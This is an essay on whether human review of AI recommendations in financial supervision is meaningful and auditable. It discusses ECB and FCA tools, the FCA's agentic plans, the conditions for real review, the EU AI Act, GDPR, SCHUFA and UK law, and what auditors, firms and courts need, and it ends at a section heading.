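# Human review of AI recommendations in financial supervision: what auditability requires and where it falls short

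## What AI does in financial supervision and what counts as a recommendation

Financial supervision is the work public authorities do to check that banks, insurers, investment firms and markets are sound and obey the rules. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises the conduct of firms and markets in the United Kingdom. Most other countries have one or more authorities of their own. "Supervisor" refers to both the authority and its staff.

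Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many supervisors have started to use AI systems that read and write text. These systems search rulebooks, summarise what firms submit, flag passages that look troubling and, in a few places, help sort firms by how much attention they seem to need. Authorities generally promise that a person still decides and that someone else can check afterwards how the decision was made. The value of both promises depends first on what the AI system gives the person who decides.

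### Supervisors and their measures

Supervisors spend most of their day reading and asking questions. Banks send them regular returns (tables of figures in a fixed format), accounts, auditors' reports, board minutes and recovery plans, which set out how the bank would restore its finances in a crisis. Inspectors also visit banks in person. In the euro area, anyone who wants to join a bank's board must pass a "fit and proper" assessment of their record and competence.

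Any action the authority then takes towards the firm is a supervisory measure. The mildest is a question, such as why deposits fell in March. A request for extra data takes the firm a little more work to answer. After an inspection, the supervisor may send findings, which are written statements that the firm falls short of a rule or of good practice, usually with a deadline for fixing the problem. Binding requirements are more severe. The 2013 EU regulation that made the ECB a bank supervisor allows it, among other things, to make a bank hold more capital, restrict or forbid the bank's payments to shareholders, set it a specific liquidity requirement, limit its business and remove members of its board. Penalties for past breaches range from public censure to large fines. The last resort is to withdraw the licence, after which the firm can no longer operate as a bank.

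Supervisory measures can influence firms even when they are not legally binding. Binding measures normally come with written reasons, a chance for the firm to reply and a right of appeal. A supervisor's phone call comes with none of these, but firms still tend to act on it. In March 2020 the ECB recommended that banks pay no dividends during the first months of the pandemic, and most banks complied even though the recommendation was not binding. Looking only at formal decisions will therefore miss much of AI's influence.

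### Language models, retrieval and agents

A large language model, the best-known form of generative AI, is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. After training on a very large amount of text, it can answer questions, translate, summarise and draft. Its best-known weakness is hallucination, in which it produces a false statement as fluent as a true one. A general-purpose model also has no access to an authority's confidential files.

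Retrieval is the usual remedy for both problems, though it only partly solves the first. The authority puts its rules, guidance and case files into a searchable collection. When a member of staff asks a question, a search program finds the passages that seem closest to it and gives them to the model with the question. The model writes an answer from those passages, ideally with a reference to each. Several authorities are building such chatbots, according to *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025), a survey of supervisors for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. One authority wants its staff to be able to look up how past disputes between firms and customers ended, so that similar cases get similar treatment. Another is testing a version that also stores how the rules relate to one another, and is still assessing whether the better context justifies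 the computing cost.

An AI agent is a language model with a goal and a set of tools. It chooses a step, such as querying a database or drafting a letter, carries it out, and uses the result to choose the next one, without needing a human prompt each time. *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (Reuters, 2025) distinguishes generative AI, which produces text, code or images from human prompts, from agentic AI, which can plan, make decisions and execute tasks towards set goals. The article is about agents that banks want to offer their customers, but the same distinction applies inside an authority. What an agent can do to a firm depends on the tools that the authority connects to it. An agent that can only read returns can at most produce a report. If it can also send email, it could send the firm a question, which is already a supervisory measure.

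### Four grades of output

It helps to sort the output of these systems by how much of the supervisor's own work is already in it.

1. Retrieving: the system finds a rule, a document or a figure and displays it.
2. Summarising: the system condenses a document, or many documents, into something shorter.
3. Assessing: the system compares the material with a rule or standard and gives a result, for instance that a recovery plan lacks a required element.
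4. Proposing a measure: the system names something that the authority should do about the firm.

An AI recommendation is an output that proposes a finding, a rating or a measure about a particular firm or person. The reviewer is the member of staff who must accept, change or reject it. Under this definition, assessing a firm or proposing a measure counts as a recommendation, but retrieving or summarising information formally does not. An authority that promises human review of recommendations therefore hasn't promised to review search results or summaries.

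The line between recommendations and other outputs is blurry. Suppose an auditor's report on a payment firm runs to 90 pages, and page 71 notes that the firm mixed its customers' money with its own for six weeks. A one-page AI summary leaves this out, though every sentence in it is true. The supervisor reads the summary, sees nothing to pursue and moves on to the next firm. The system proposed no finding, but the outcome is the same as if it had proposed "no action" and the supervisor had agreed. Plain retrieval can have the same effect when a search finds a passage but misses a later amendment, because the reference only shows where the passage came from.

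A list of firms to inspect influences the decision even more. Suppose a team is responsible for 1,000 firms, has time to inspect 40 this year, and takes the top 40 from an AI ranking. If a firm is on the list by mistake, the inspectors will probably notice during the visit, and they will have wasted only that visit. The other 960 firms get no visit, and nobody checks whether that was right, because the team received no recommendation about them. The team could carefully review every entry on the list and still miss the ranking's worst error, which is leaving out a firm that needed inspection.

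One authority in Prenio's survey has developed a tool that comes close to this. Payment firms send the authority yearly compliance reports from their external auditors, which are long and arrive as scans, slides and tables in no common format. The tool extracts the text, summarises it by topic and sorts it by level of compliance. Supervisors see the results on a dashboard, which helps them pick out firms for upcoming examinations and firms that should face enforcement action. The tool therefore retrieves, summarises and assesses information, but does not propose a measure.

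Another authority is developing a tool that reads the minutes of board meetings. It is meant to report which topics the board covered, how diverse the opinions were, how much each director dominated the discussion and how much reputational risk the institution runs. For a supervisor judging whether the board works properly, the dominance figure is close to a rating of a named person, even though it may look like a neutral measurement.

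Drafting is easy to overlook. Prenio classes it as basic document processing, alongside translation, and most of the tools already in use belong to that group. But the documents include inspection reports and supervisory decisions, and staff widely use public tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot for this kind of work. Unless the supervisor gives the model a conclusion along with the notes, the model goes beyond helping with the wording and produces the first version of the finding.

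It is more workable to treat an AI output as a recommendation when nobody looks at the underlying material independently than to count every output that influences a supervisor. Every search engine influences its users, so the broader definition would require reviewers to sign off each lookup and would make the term useless. A summary that a supervisor reads before the full report is a convenience, but one that replaces the report contains a hidden assessment that nothing else in the report matters, and it deserves the same scrutiny as an open recommendation.

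By this test, the same software's output can count as a recommendation in one team but not in another. An authority therefore has to find out how staff use the tool, rather than classify it once when buying or building it. A-Team Insight's *Insights from the Mills Review for Wholesale Surveillance* makes a related point about trading surveillance alerts. An agent that closes an alert has more authority than one that summarises it, even if the same model does both.

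### Tools in use

Of the 42 authorities that answered Prenio's survey between January and March 2025, 32 were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI for supervision. Only 12 were already using it, and advanced and emerging economies differed little. At most authorities with tools in use, staff could choose whether to use them. Only one authority reported a tool that a supervisory process depended on. The experiments clustered in the more ambitious areas of answering questions about the rules and checking firms' documents against them.

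The respondents all belong to a network of authorities that exchange experience on supervisory technology, so the share of users among all the world's supervisors was probably lower at the time. The answers are also more than a year and a half old, and AI models have improved a great deal since, so today's share is probably higher. Authorities named inaccurate output and getting staff to accept the tools as the two main obstacles to bringing them into their work, yet some also expected the tools to give them more accurate information. Prenio guesses that authorities worry less about hallucination when a tool only supplies supplementary information that supervisors can choose whether to use. That is reasonable as long as staff do treat the output as a supplement, but they may read an optional summary and nothing else.

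The ECB has a whole family of tools. Machado (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and supervision*, a speech by the ECB's Pedro Machado, a member of its Supervisory Board, called them "early deployments" and described what the main ones do:

- Athena searches millions of pages, summarises key points and finds relevant guidance or information about banks, with the sources visible.
- Heimdall reads the questionnaires that banks submit for fit and proper assessments, translates them where necessary and highlights passages for a supervisor to look at.
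- Medusa brings together the documents on supervisory findings and measures, with search, reports and statistics.
- Delphi combines market indicators with information from social media on one dashboard, to give early warning of risks at individual banks and in the sector.

A fifth tool, Navi, draws the ownership and funding links within banking groups. Athena and Medusa mostly retrieve and summarise. Heimdall and Delphi are harder to classify. Machado rightly stressed that Heimdall only does preparatory work and does not decide. But highlighting some answers in a questionnaire treats the rest as less important, and the questionnaire is used to decide whether a particular person may help to run a bank. Delphi's risk signals also go some way towards an assessment.

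Machado also said in the speech that supervisors would "soon" be able to query the ECB's central store of banking data in plain English. The ECB was also building a single "cockpit" combining dashboards, documents and AI assistants, with explanations for its flags. Machado said that some of the tools under development would enable more effective supervisory measures, but did not say whether any of them would propose measures.

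### The FCA's plans for agents

The FCA's published plans go further, and its caseload is one likely reason. It regulates about 35,500 firms, and roughly 60,000 more businesses, including law firms and accountants, are due to come under its anti-money-laundering supervision. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) concluded that staff alone could not cover the increase and the FCA would need software to read filings, rank risk and point investigators to the worst offenders. This is trade-press commentary, but it is consistent with the FCA's decision to keep its planned headcount flat for 2026/27. Such software would produce the kind of ranked list where nobody reviews what is left out.

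The most concrete and most modest of the plans is the FCA's use of generative AI to review documents from firms. In its work programme of March 2026, the FCA (2026) said that, after successful testing, it would begin to roll this out across authorisations (the licensing of firms) and supervision. Three months later, Rathi (2026), the FCA's chief executive, said in the speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that the authority was "exploring" agentic AI as a "first responder" in wholesale markets, where it takes in a billion rows of data a day. The aim is to use agents alongside supervisors' judgement to tackle market abuse faster.

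In July 2026 the FCA published *The Mills Review*, a review of AI in retail finance that its board had commissioned from Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. Mills called an "Agentic Supervisory Model" necessary for detecting risks that run across the whole system. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* says that under this model the FCA could use AI in authorisation, supervision and enforcement, with agents doing the first sorting of what firms submit. Aveni's *Mills Review findings*, a blog post from an AI vendor, adds that the agents would eventually test firms' evidence against expectations and generate requests for information. If that is right, the agents would propose supervisory measures, since a request for information is among the lightest of these.

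The review has its own five-level scale for autonomy, named after the role left to the human: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer only monitors results while the AI acts continuously within preset limits. Slaughter and May reported that the FCA's own AI should go as far as the consultant and approver levels but not observer, with people responsible for key decisions. This scale describes the human's role, while the four grades describe the AI's output, so an output can rank high on one and low on the other. For example, a simple summary may go into the file without anyone checking it, while a proposed fine waits for a committee.

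At the launch of the review, the FCA indicated that it expected to move towards the agentic model, according to Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*. On 19 October 2026 it said it planned to become an "agentic regulator", automate more of its supervisory work and intervene more quickly, as Law360 reported in *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. The same day Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, described agentic tools for supervising the transaction reports of about 9,000 smaller wholesale firms, including a "market first responder agent". *FCA Official Says Hundreds Applied for Senior AI Roles as Oversight Grows* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported her remarks but did not make clear whether the agent was already in use.

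Three days later, a draft speech by Rathi, covered in EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026), still described what agents could do. They could review cases, bring together returns and intelligence, and flag gaps for staff. The draft left difficult judgements to human specialists and gave no timetable. The document review therefore looks closest to everyday use of everything the FCA has announced, while agents that handle whole cases are still an intention.

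### The invented case of Bank A

As publicly described, none of the tools above proposes a specific order to a specific bank, though the plans point in that direction. The following example, in which both Bank A and the AI system are invented, illustrates what a reviewer would have to deal with.

The system recommends that Bank A suspend its dividend and hold more liquid assets. Under the recommendation, the reviewer sees four claims:

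1. The bank's liquidity ratio fell from 128% to 109% in two quarters. The minimum is 100%.
2. The ten largest depositors hold 31% of deposits.
3. This breaches the bank's internal limit of 25%.
4. The board never discussed it.

The liquidity ratio compares the assets a bank can quickly turn into cash with the cash it would lose in thirty days of severe stress. Large depositors matter because a handful of them can withdraw a great deal of money in a few days. An internal limit is one a bank sets for itself, unlike the regulatory minimum ratio. If Bank A suspends its dividend, it keeps the money it would have paid to shareholders.

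The output proposes two measures, both of which fall within the ECB's binding powers over banks. It supports them with figures that the system has looked up or calculated, a comparison with a limit, and a statement that something did not happen in the boardroom. These different kinds of claim all appear on the screen in the same typeface and the same confident tone, and the reviewer has to accept, change or reject the recommendation.

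## When human review is meaningful

The reviewer of the hypothetical recommendation about Bank A can complete the review with one click. Whether that click is a real decision depends on conditions the screen doesn't show, such as whether the reviewer is allowed to reject the recommendation and how many others are waiting. The usual term for this safeguard, "human in the loop", doesn't specify these conditions.

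### In, on and over the loop

A human in the loop must act on each recommendation before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and steps in when something looks wrong. A human over the loop sets the system's aims and limits and afterwards reviews totals, without looking at most individual cases. "Over the loop" is the least settled of these terms, and the European Commission's expert group on AI used "human in command" for much the same role in its 2019 ethics guidelines.

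Suppose an AI system writes to firms whose returns are late. A supervisor in the loop approves each letter before it is sent. A supervisor on the loop watches the queue and can stop a letter, but otherwise the letters go out at five o'clock. A head of department over the loop decides that the system may write to any firm whose return is more than five days late, and checks once a month how many letters went out and how many firms complained that they had filed on time.

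If the reviewer does nothing, a letter stays in the queue when the reviewer is in the loop, but goes out when the reviewer is on the loop. The first arrangement is usually safer for an order to a bank, but inaction can also do harm. If depositors start withdrawing their money from Bank A on a Friday evening, a recommendation that waits until Monday for review may come too late.

An organisation may need people in several of these positions at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues for at least three layers of oversight. Real-time overseers correct or halt single outputs, as a radiologist does with an AI-written report on a patient. Systemic overseers monitor results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. Real-time oversight includes people in the loop and people on the loop, while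 systemic oversight is close to being over the loop.

Terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's position in the process, which they can hold without controlling anything. A supervisor who releases 200 letters unread is in the loop but has less control than a colleague on the loop who reads ten and stops two.

### The conditions of meaningful review

Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, competence, time and independent information to reach a different result, and a real chance of doing so if the recommendation is wrong.

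A reviewer with authority can reject a recommendation or accept only part of it. The reviewer of Bank A's case, for example, should be able to agree to the extra liquid assets but reject the dividend suspension. Refusing should also take about as much effort as approving. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a memo to a director, most reviewers will have only formal authority.

A competent reviewer understands both banking and the tool. The reviewer has to know that a liquidity ratio of 109% is still above the minimum, and that a retrieval system can miss a document without giving any sign. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that to intervene, an overseer needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to act on it. On a panel summarised in GFTN's *The Governance of Agentic AI and Frontier Models in Financial Services* (2026), Brando Benifei, a member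 of the European Parliament, said that oversight in financial firms is meaningless if the people doing it don't understand the system's data, its limits and when to challenge it.

Time is the easiest condition to check, because it is mostly arithmetic. Suppose two reviewers have 60 working hours a week between them and the system produces 300 recommendations a week. They have 12 minutes for each. If reading the liquidity return, the list of depositors, the bank's internal limits and the board minutes takes 90 minutes, they can properly review only 40 recommendations a week, however well trained or willing they are.

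Independent information is any relevant information the reviewer gets from a source other than the AI system, such as a conversation with the bank's treasurer, a search the reviewer ran, or the original return. Without it, the reviewer can check whether the recommendation is internally consistent but is unlikely to notice what it leaves out.

The last condition, a real chance of a different result, depends on how the reviewer uses the other four. An authority could meet those four and still employ a reviewer who approves everything out of habit. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

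### Four hard cases

Suppose a reviewer approves a correct recommendation in twenty seconds. The quality of the review depends on what would have happened if the recommendation had been wrong, and neither the correct result nor the time taken shows that. If the recommendation is to remind a firm that its return is three days late, twenty seconds is enough to check the date. It may also be enough for a reviewer who spent the previous week on Bank A's liquidity and recognised every figure. A reviewer who had never seen the file could not check even the first of the four claims about Bank A in that time. A short review is therefore a reason to ask questions, and an authority can answer them only by looking at how the same reviewer handles recommendations that are wrong.

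A reviewer who studies a recommendation for an hour but cannot refuse it is doing analysis, which may be excellent, but not review. If the reviewer can send an objection to someone who will read it and is able to refuse the recommendation, the two may together carry out a meaningful review. The authority can't combine one person's study with another's power to refuse and count that as review if the two don't communicate.

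**A reviewer refuses at random.** This person has full authority and changes results all the time. Suppose 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong and the reviewer refuses ten, chosen by lot. On average, two of the ten will be wrong and eight right, so 18 wrong recommendations go through and eight good ones are lost. A careful colleague might also refuse ten, of which nine are wrong. Both have a refusal rate of 10%, which is why an authority that points to its refusal rate as proof of real review hasn't proved much. The useful quantity is the difference between two shares:

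*D* − *F* = (share of wrong recommendations refused) − (share of right recommendations refused)

For the random reviewer, both shares are 10%, so the difference is zero. For the careful reviewer, the difference is 45% minus 1.25%, or about 44 percentage points. The "real chance" in the definition therefore has to mean a chance that depends on whether the recommendation is right. *D* is the detection rate, and experiments on reviewers give some idea of how high it gets in practice.

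**Even a diligent reviewer sees only the documents that the AI retrieved.** The fourth claim about Bank A was that the board never discussed the concentration of deposits. Suppose the system retrieved the minutes of the full board but missed those of its risk committee. The committee had reported to the board on this concentration in a paper attached to the May meeting. The reviewer reads every page retrieved, finds no discussion, and confirms the claim, and reading more carefully would only make them more confident in it. The same reviewer would catch a misquoted figure, because the correct one is in the retrieved documents, so the review is meaningful for that kind of error but not for omissions.

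A fully independent review would mean redoing the whole job without the system, which would leave little point in having it. A reasonable compromise is to independently check the claims on which the measure depends. If the order to Bank A rests on the claim that its board never discussed an issue, the reviewer should search the minutes by hand or ask the bank.

### "A person approved it, so it is that person's decision"

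When an AI-assisted decision turns out badly, the authority can usually point to a name in the file. The argument from that name to responsibility is short, and it leaves out most of its premises. In full it would run like this:

1. The reviewer approved the recommendation.
2. The reviewer could have refused it.
3. The reviewer understood what they were approving and on what grounds.
4. The reviewer had some grounds other than the system's own output.
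5. Those grounds made a difference: had they pointed the other way, the reviewer would probably have refused.
6. Therefore the decision was the reviewer's own.

A click is enough to establish premise 1. Premise 2 requires authority, premise 3 requires competence and time, premise 4 requires independent information, and premise 5 requires a real chance of a different result. People who use the short version of the argument establish only premise 1 before drawing the conclusion.

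The short version works in law, where a valid signature can make the order to Bank A a decision of the authority, however little anyone thought about it, and the bank can appeal against it as such. But that establishes only who is legally bound by the decision, not who chose the measure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. If premises 2 to 5 all fail for a reviewer, the reviewer triggers the execution, but the choice of measure came from the system.

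A negligent reviewer is a harder case for the full version. Suppose a reviewer had the authority, training, time and access to all the files, but approved without reading. Premises 3 to 5 would be false and the review worthless, yet most people would rightly hold the reviewer responsible, because the reviewer could have done better. So people can be blamed for wasting an opportunity to review as well as for a real decision, but not if they never had that opportunity, as with twelve minutes for a 90-minute task. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, and create an illusion of human control.

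If the reviewer isn't responsible in such a case, somebody else may be. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), a philosophical paper by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, offers a way to look for that person. The paper was prompted largely by the debate on autonomous weapons. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will and responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. It turns this theory into two conditions for a whole system, including the people and institutions around the machine.

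- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing:** it is possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands its capabilities and effects, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible.

In Bank A's case, the relevant reasons include protecting depositors and not harming a sound bank without cause. Suppose the liquidity ratio fell only because the bank put a figure in the wrong column. If the order would still go out, the arrangement fails tracking because its outcome does not depend on those reasons, even if three people signed the order. A reviewer who refuses recommendations at random fails tracking for the same reason. Tracing may lead past the reviewer to the head of department, who knew what the system could miss and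 still allowed only twelve minutes per case.

The account applies fairly well to supervision as well as weapons because neither tracking nor tracing depends on lethal force, although a bank, unlike a person killed by a weapon, can appeal. However, it doesn't specify how closely a system must track reasons, or whose reasons take priority when staff disagree. The tracing condition is also too easy to satisfy, since an authority can name an executive and send them on a course. The account is best used together with the conditions of meaningful review, which are narrower but which an authority can check in an individual reviewer's work.

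### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European data protection law and the EU's AI Act treat human involvement differently. Under data protection law, involving a person in a decision can take it outside the rule on automated decisions. Under the AI Act, human oversight is one of the duties, and adding a person does not remove the others.

Article 14 of the Act applies only to AI systems classed as high-risk. It puts the main duty on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it into service, which can be the authority itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, the system's design must enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's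 advice even when other available information contradicts it. The article requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

Of the conditions for meaningful review, this secures the technical means to refuse and supports competence, but it doesn't mention time or information from outside the system. Article 26 fills part of the gap by requiring the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Even so, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can add an on-screen warning about over-reliance, but it doesn't control whether the reviewer's workload allows 12 minutes or 90 for a review.

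The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities' high-risk systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were missing. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then.

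Article 14 will probably never cover most supervisory tools, so the dates hardly matter for them. Annex III is an exhaustive list of high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, essential services and law enforcement, but not financial supervision. The list does include scoring individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance, but banks and insurers use those tools, not supervisors. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, add that where a listed use concerns "natural persons", meaning human beings, it does not cover a system intended to assess only companies. The system that recommends that Bank A suspend its dividend is therefore not high-risk.

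Fit and proper checks are less clear because they judge a person. The nearest entry under employment covers recruiting or selecting people, but the bank does the selecting. The supervisor decides whether the person may take the post, which is more like granting a licence. The law enforcement category might also apply, but Recital 59 of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, excludes tools for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities and financial intelligence units. It doesn't name financial supervisors, though the same reasoning seems to cover their administrative work. An authority that also investigates crimes such as insider dealing would have to assess the tools it uses in those investigations separately. A fit and proper tool is probably outside both categories, but this is an argument by analogy, and no court can have tested it because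 the rules don't yet apply.

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission states that human involvement has no effect on whether a tool falls under a listed use. The kind of involvement can help show that a system performs only a preparatory task, which is one ground for exemption, but a system that profiles people can never be exempt. An authority also can't avoid the rules by splitting the work among several AI agents, because the Commission would assess them together as one system.

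The AI literacy duty in Article 4 does cover ordinary supervisory tools, because it applies to every organisation that uses AI in its work, whatever the system's risk class. The Omnibus softened this duty, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the European Union made explicit that they need not guarantee any particular level of it. Article 4 is therefore a weak legal basis for the competence condition.

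### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The ECB falls under a separate regulation for EU institutions, whose Article 24 has nearly the same wording.

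The GDPR right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing would be worthless if any human click were enough to avoid it. European data protection authorities therefore wrote in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018 that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

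The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, because the agency would claim not to decide and the lender would be unable to explain the score.

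If a supervisor's tool scored candidates for bank boards and staff rejected nearly everyone with a low score, the score could count as the decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA, even if a staff member signed the letter. The ruling doesn't apply perfectly, because it concerned two separate organisations, while an authority both produces and uses its own score. Still, a court could reach a similar result if it found that the staff's involvement was only a token gesture. The ECB's Heimdall, which translates questionnaires and highlights passages, is very different from this example. The tool in Prenio's survey that measures how much each director dominates board meetings could come closer if supervisors relied on that figure to remove a director.

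Article 22 protects only human beings. A director whom the authority finds unfit can invoke it, as can a financial adviser who trades as an individual and loses a licence. Bank A can't invoke it and must rely on administrative law, which gives it the right to reasons, a hearing and an appeal. None of these rights requires a meaningful human review of the AI recommendation itself.

### The UK rules

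The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. They define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

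Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. Outside sensitive categories such as health data, UK organisations may generally take significant decisions by machine alone. They must then tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. If the FCA's human check on a decision about a senior manager were not meaningful, the decision would not automatically be unlawful, but the FCA would have to provide these safeguards. It might not have done so if it wrongly believed that the check was meaningful.

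In AI guidance that predates the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said reviewers should be active, weigh and interpret the recommendation, have the authority and competence to go against it, and consider all the available input data as well as other factors. These expectations are close to the conditions of authority, competence and independent information, closer than anything in Article 14. But the UK rules, like the GDPR, cover only decisions about individuals. They leave out the FCA's findings and orders against companies, which make up most of its supervisory measures.

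### The ECB's position

The legal protection of meaningful review is thus weakest for the measures that supervisors take most often. The remaining protection is largely what authorities promise voluntarily. In the October 2025 speech on the ECB's AI tools, Machado said that for any "material output that affects banks" the ECB keeps human understanding and judgement "at its heart", and not merely "in the loop". This commitment covers companies, which the statutes don't, and it rightly treats being in the loop as too little. But Bank A could not enforce a commitment made in a speech, and the word "material" could let the ECB exclude a summary even when it determines what a supervisor never reads.

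The practices Machado described alongside it meet some of the conditions better than others. Training and a habit of mutual challenge support competence, since they are meant to keep staff able to question AI output. Machado also expects the tools to free time for challenging conclusions. To deal with hallucination, the ECB keeps the evidence "one click away", but the system selects that evidence, so the link would not have helped the reviewer who never saw the risk committee's minutes. Machado described a better way to deal with missing evidence when discussing banks that use AI to write what supervisors then use AI to read. In those cases, the ECB samples raw data, compares the banks' accounts with independent indicators and questions "anything that looks too neat". Machado did not say who may overrule a recommendation, or whether the ECB measures how often its reviewers catch a wrong one.

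## What auditability means and who needs it

Authorities that use AI promise that someone can check their decisions afterwards. A decision is auditable if a person who took no part in it can later establish what the authority decided, on what basis and through whom, and can test whether that basis holds. An authority can meet some of these requirements and miss others, so it helps to consider them separately.

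### Four abilities

Suppose the order to Bank A went out, and a year later someone wants to check it. That person may need four abilities, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. Reconstructing: finding out what happened, for instance that the system produced its recommendation on a Tuesday from six documents and the order followed on Thursday.
2. Attributing: linking each step to a person or a system version, such as who wrote the instructions, which model answered them and who approved the result.
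3. Testing: checking whether the grounds were true and whether they were sufficient.
4. Contesting: getting someone with the power to change the result to look at it again.

Good software can supply most of the first two. Testing also requires expertise, because even if all four claims about Bank A are true, they may not justify suspending its dividend while its liquidity ratio is above the minimum. Contesting requires a legal right, a deadline that hasn't passed and a body that can overturn the decision. The order isn't strict, though, since Bank A could win an appeal on a point of law without anyone knowing which model version was running.

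A recent American case involved all four. In April 2025 US officials cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. To pick them, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team, had pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked it to say in under 120 characters whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). In May 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that the DOGE officials had no statutory authority to make them.

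The court relied heavily on the prompts and outputs to reconstruct the decisions, according to Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* (2026), a law firm's summary. The court attributed the classifications to the officials who chose the tool and rejected the argument that any bias came from ChatGPT. The government's grounds for the decisions proved weak when tested. ChatGPT had linked a study of whaling to DEI, the staff had not opened the applications, and the court found no example of a person disagreeing with an AI rationale and acting differently. The government had at first failed to produce some of the ChatGPT material. The ruling concerns grants and the US Constitution, so it sets no standard for bank supervision. But the plaintiffs could have shown much less if they had had only the termination letters, which they described as materially identical.

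### Auditability and its near-synonyms

Transparency is openness about how an authority works, which is different from auditability. Only 5% of financial authorities publish reports on how AI affects their supervisory decisions, according to survey figures that Resch quotes in *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems*. An authority in that 5% could still have no record of why it acted against a particular bank. Another authority could keep a complete file on every bank that its auditors can check but the public can't see.

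Explainability means that people can understand how a system arrives at its output. A system might explain clearly that Bank A's liquidity fell too fast, but if the authority has since overwritten the bank's return, nobody can check the figure against it. A reviewer may also be able to compare the 109% figure with the return without knowing why an opaque model flagged Bank A. A model's stated reasons may differ from its real ones, but that is a separate problem.

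A process is reproducible if the same inputs give the same output every time. That output can still be wrong, as when a program reads the wrong column on every run, and rerunning the process won't show who approved the result. Language models often word their answers differently from one run to the next, which makes the answers hard to reproduce, but an auditor can still check a stored answer against its sources.

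Accountability means that somebody has to answer for the decision. It can exist without auditability, as when a head of supervision resigns over an order that nobody can reconstruct. A decision with a perfect file is auditable, but nobody is accountable for it if no one has a duty to respond to what the file contains.

### Four audiences

The reviewer needs to test the recommendation before the decision and may have twelve minutes to do it. A complete technical record would help less than a short list of claims with their sources and a note of which collections the system did not search.

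Internal auditors examine recommendations after reviewers do and have more time. They look for patterns across many cases, so they need every recommendation, including the ones reviewers rejected. If the authority keeps only the approved cases, its auditors can't work out how often reviewers disagree with the system, or whether disagreement dropped after a software update. Auditors also need to know which version of the system produced each recommendation, which matters little to a reviewer.

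The supervised firm usually knows its own facts better than anyone else. Bank A, for example, could send in the risk committee's paper to refute a claim that its board never discussed the concentration of deposits. The firm needs the authority's facts and objections in plain words, early enough to reply. It is not entitled to other banks' data, even if the system compared the firm with those banks.

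An appeal body or court has to judge the decision as it stood when the authority took it, so it needs the reasons the authority had and the evidence available at the time, along with the firm's objections and the authority's replies. Reasons that staff write after the appeal arrives are worth much less, and a language model can produce convincing ones in seconds.

The same file can't serve everyone. A 400-page file that satisfies a court would be too long for the reviewer to use, and the authority could not give the firm a file with all the peer comparisons that auditors want. The authority can keep one full record and take different extracts from it, as long as it doesn't build the record around the needs of the reviewer, who in practice will ask first.

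### What the ECB owes a bank

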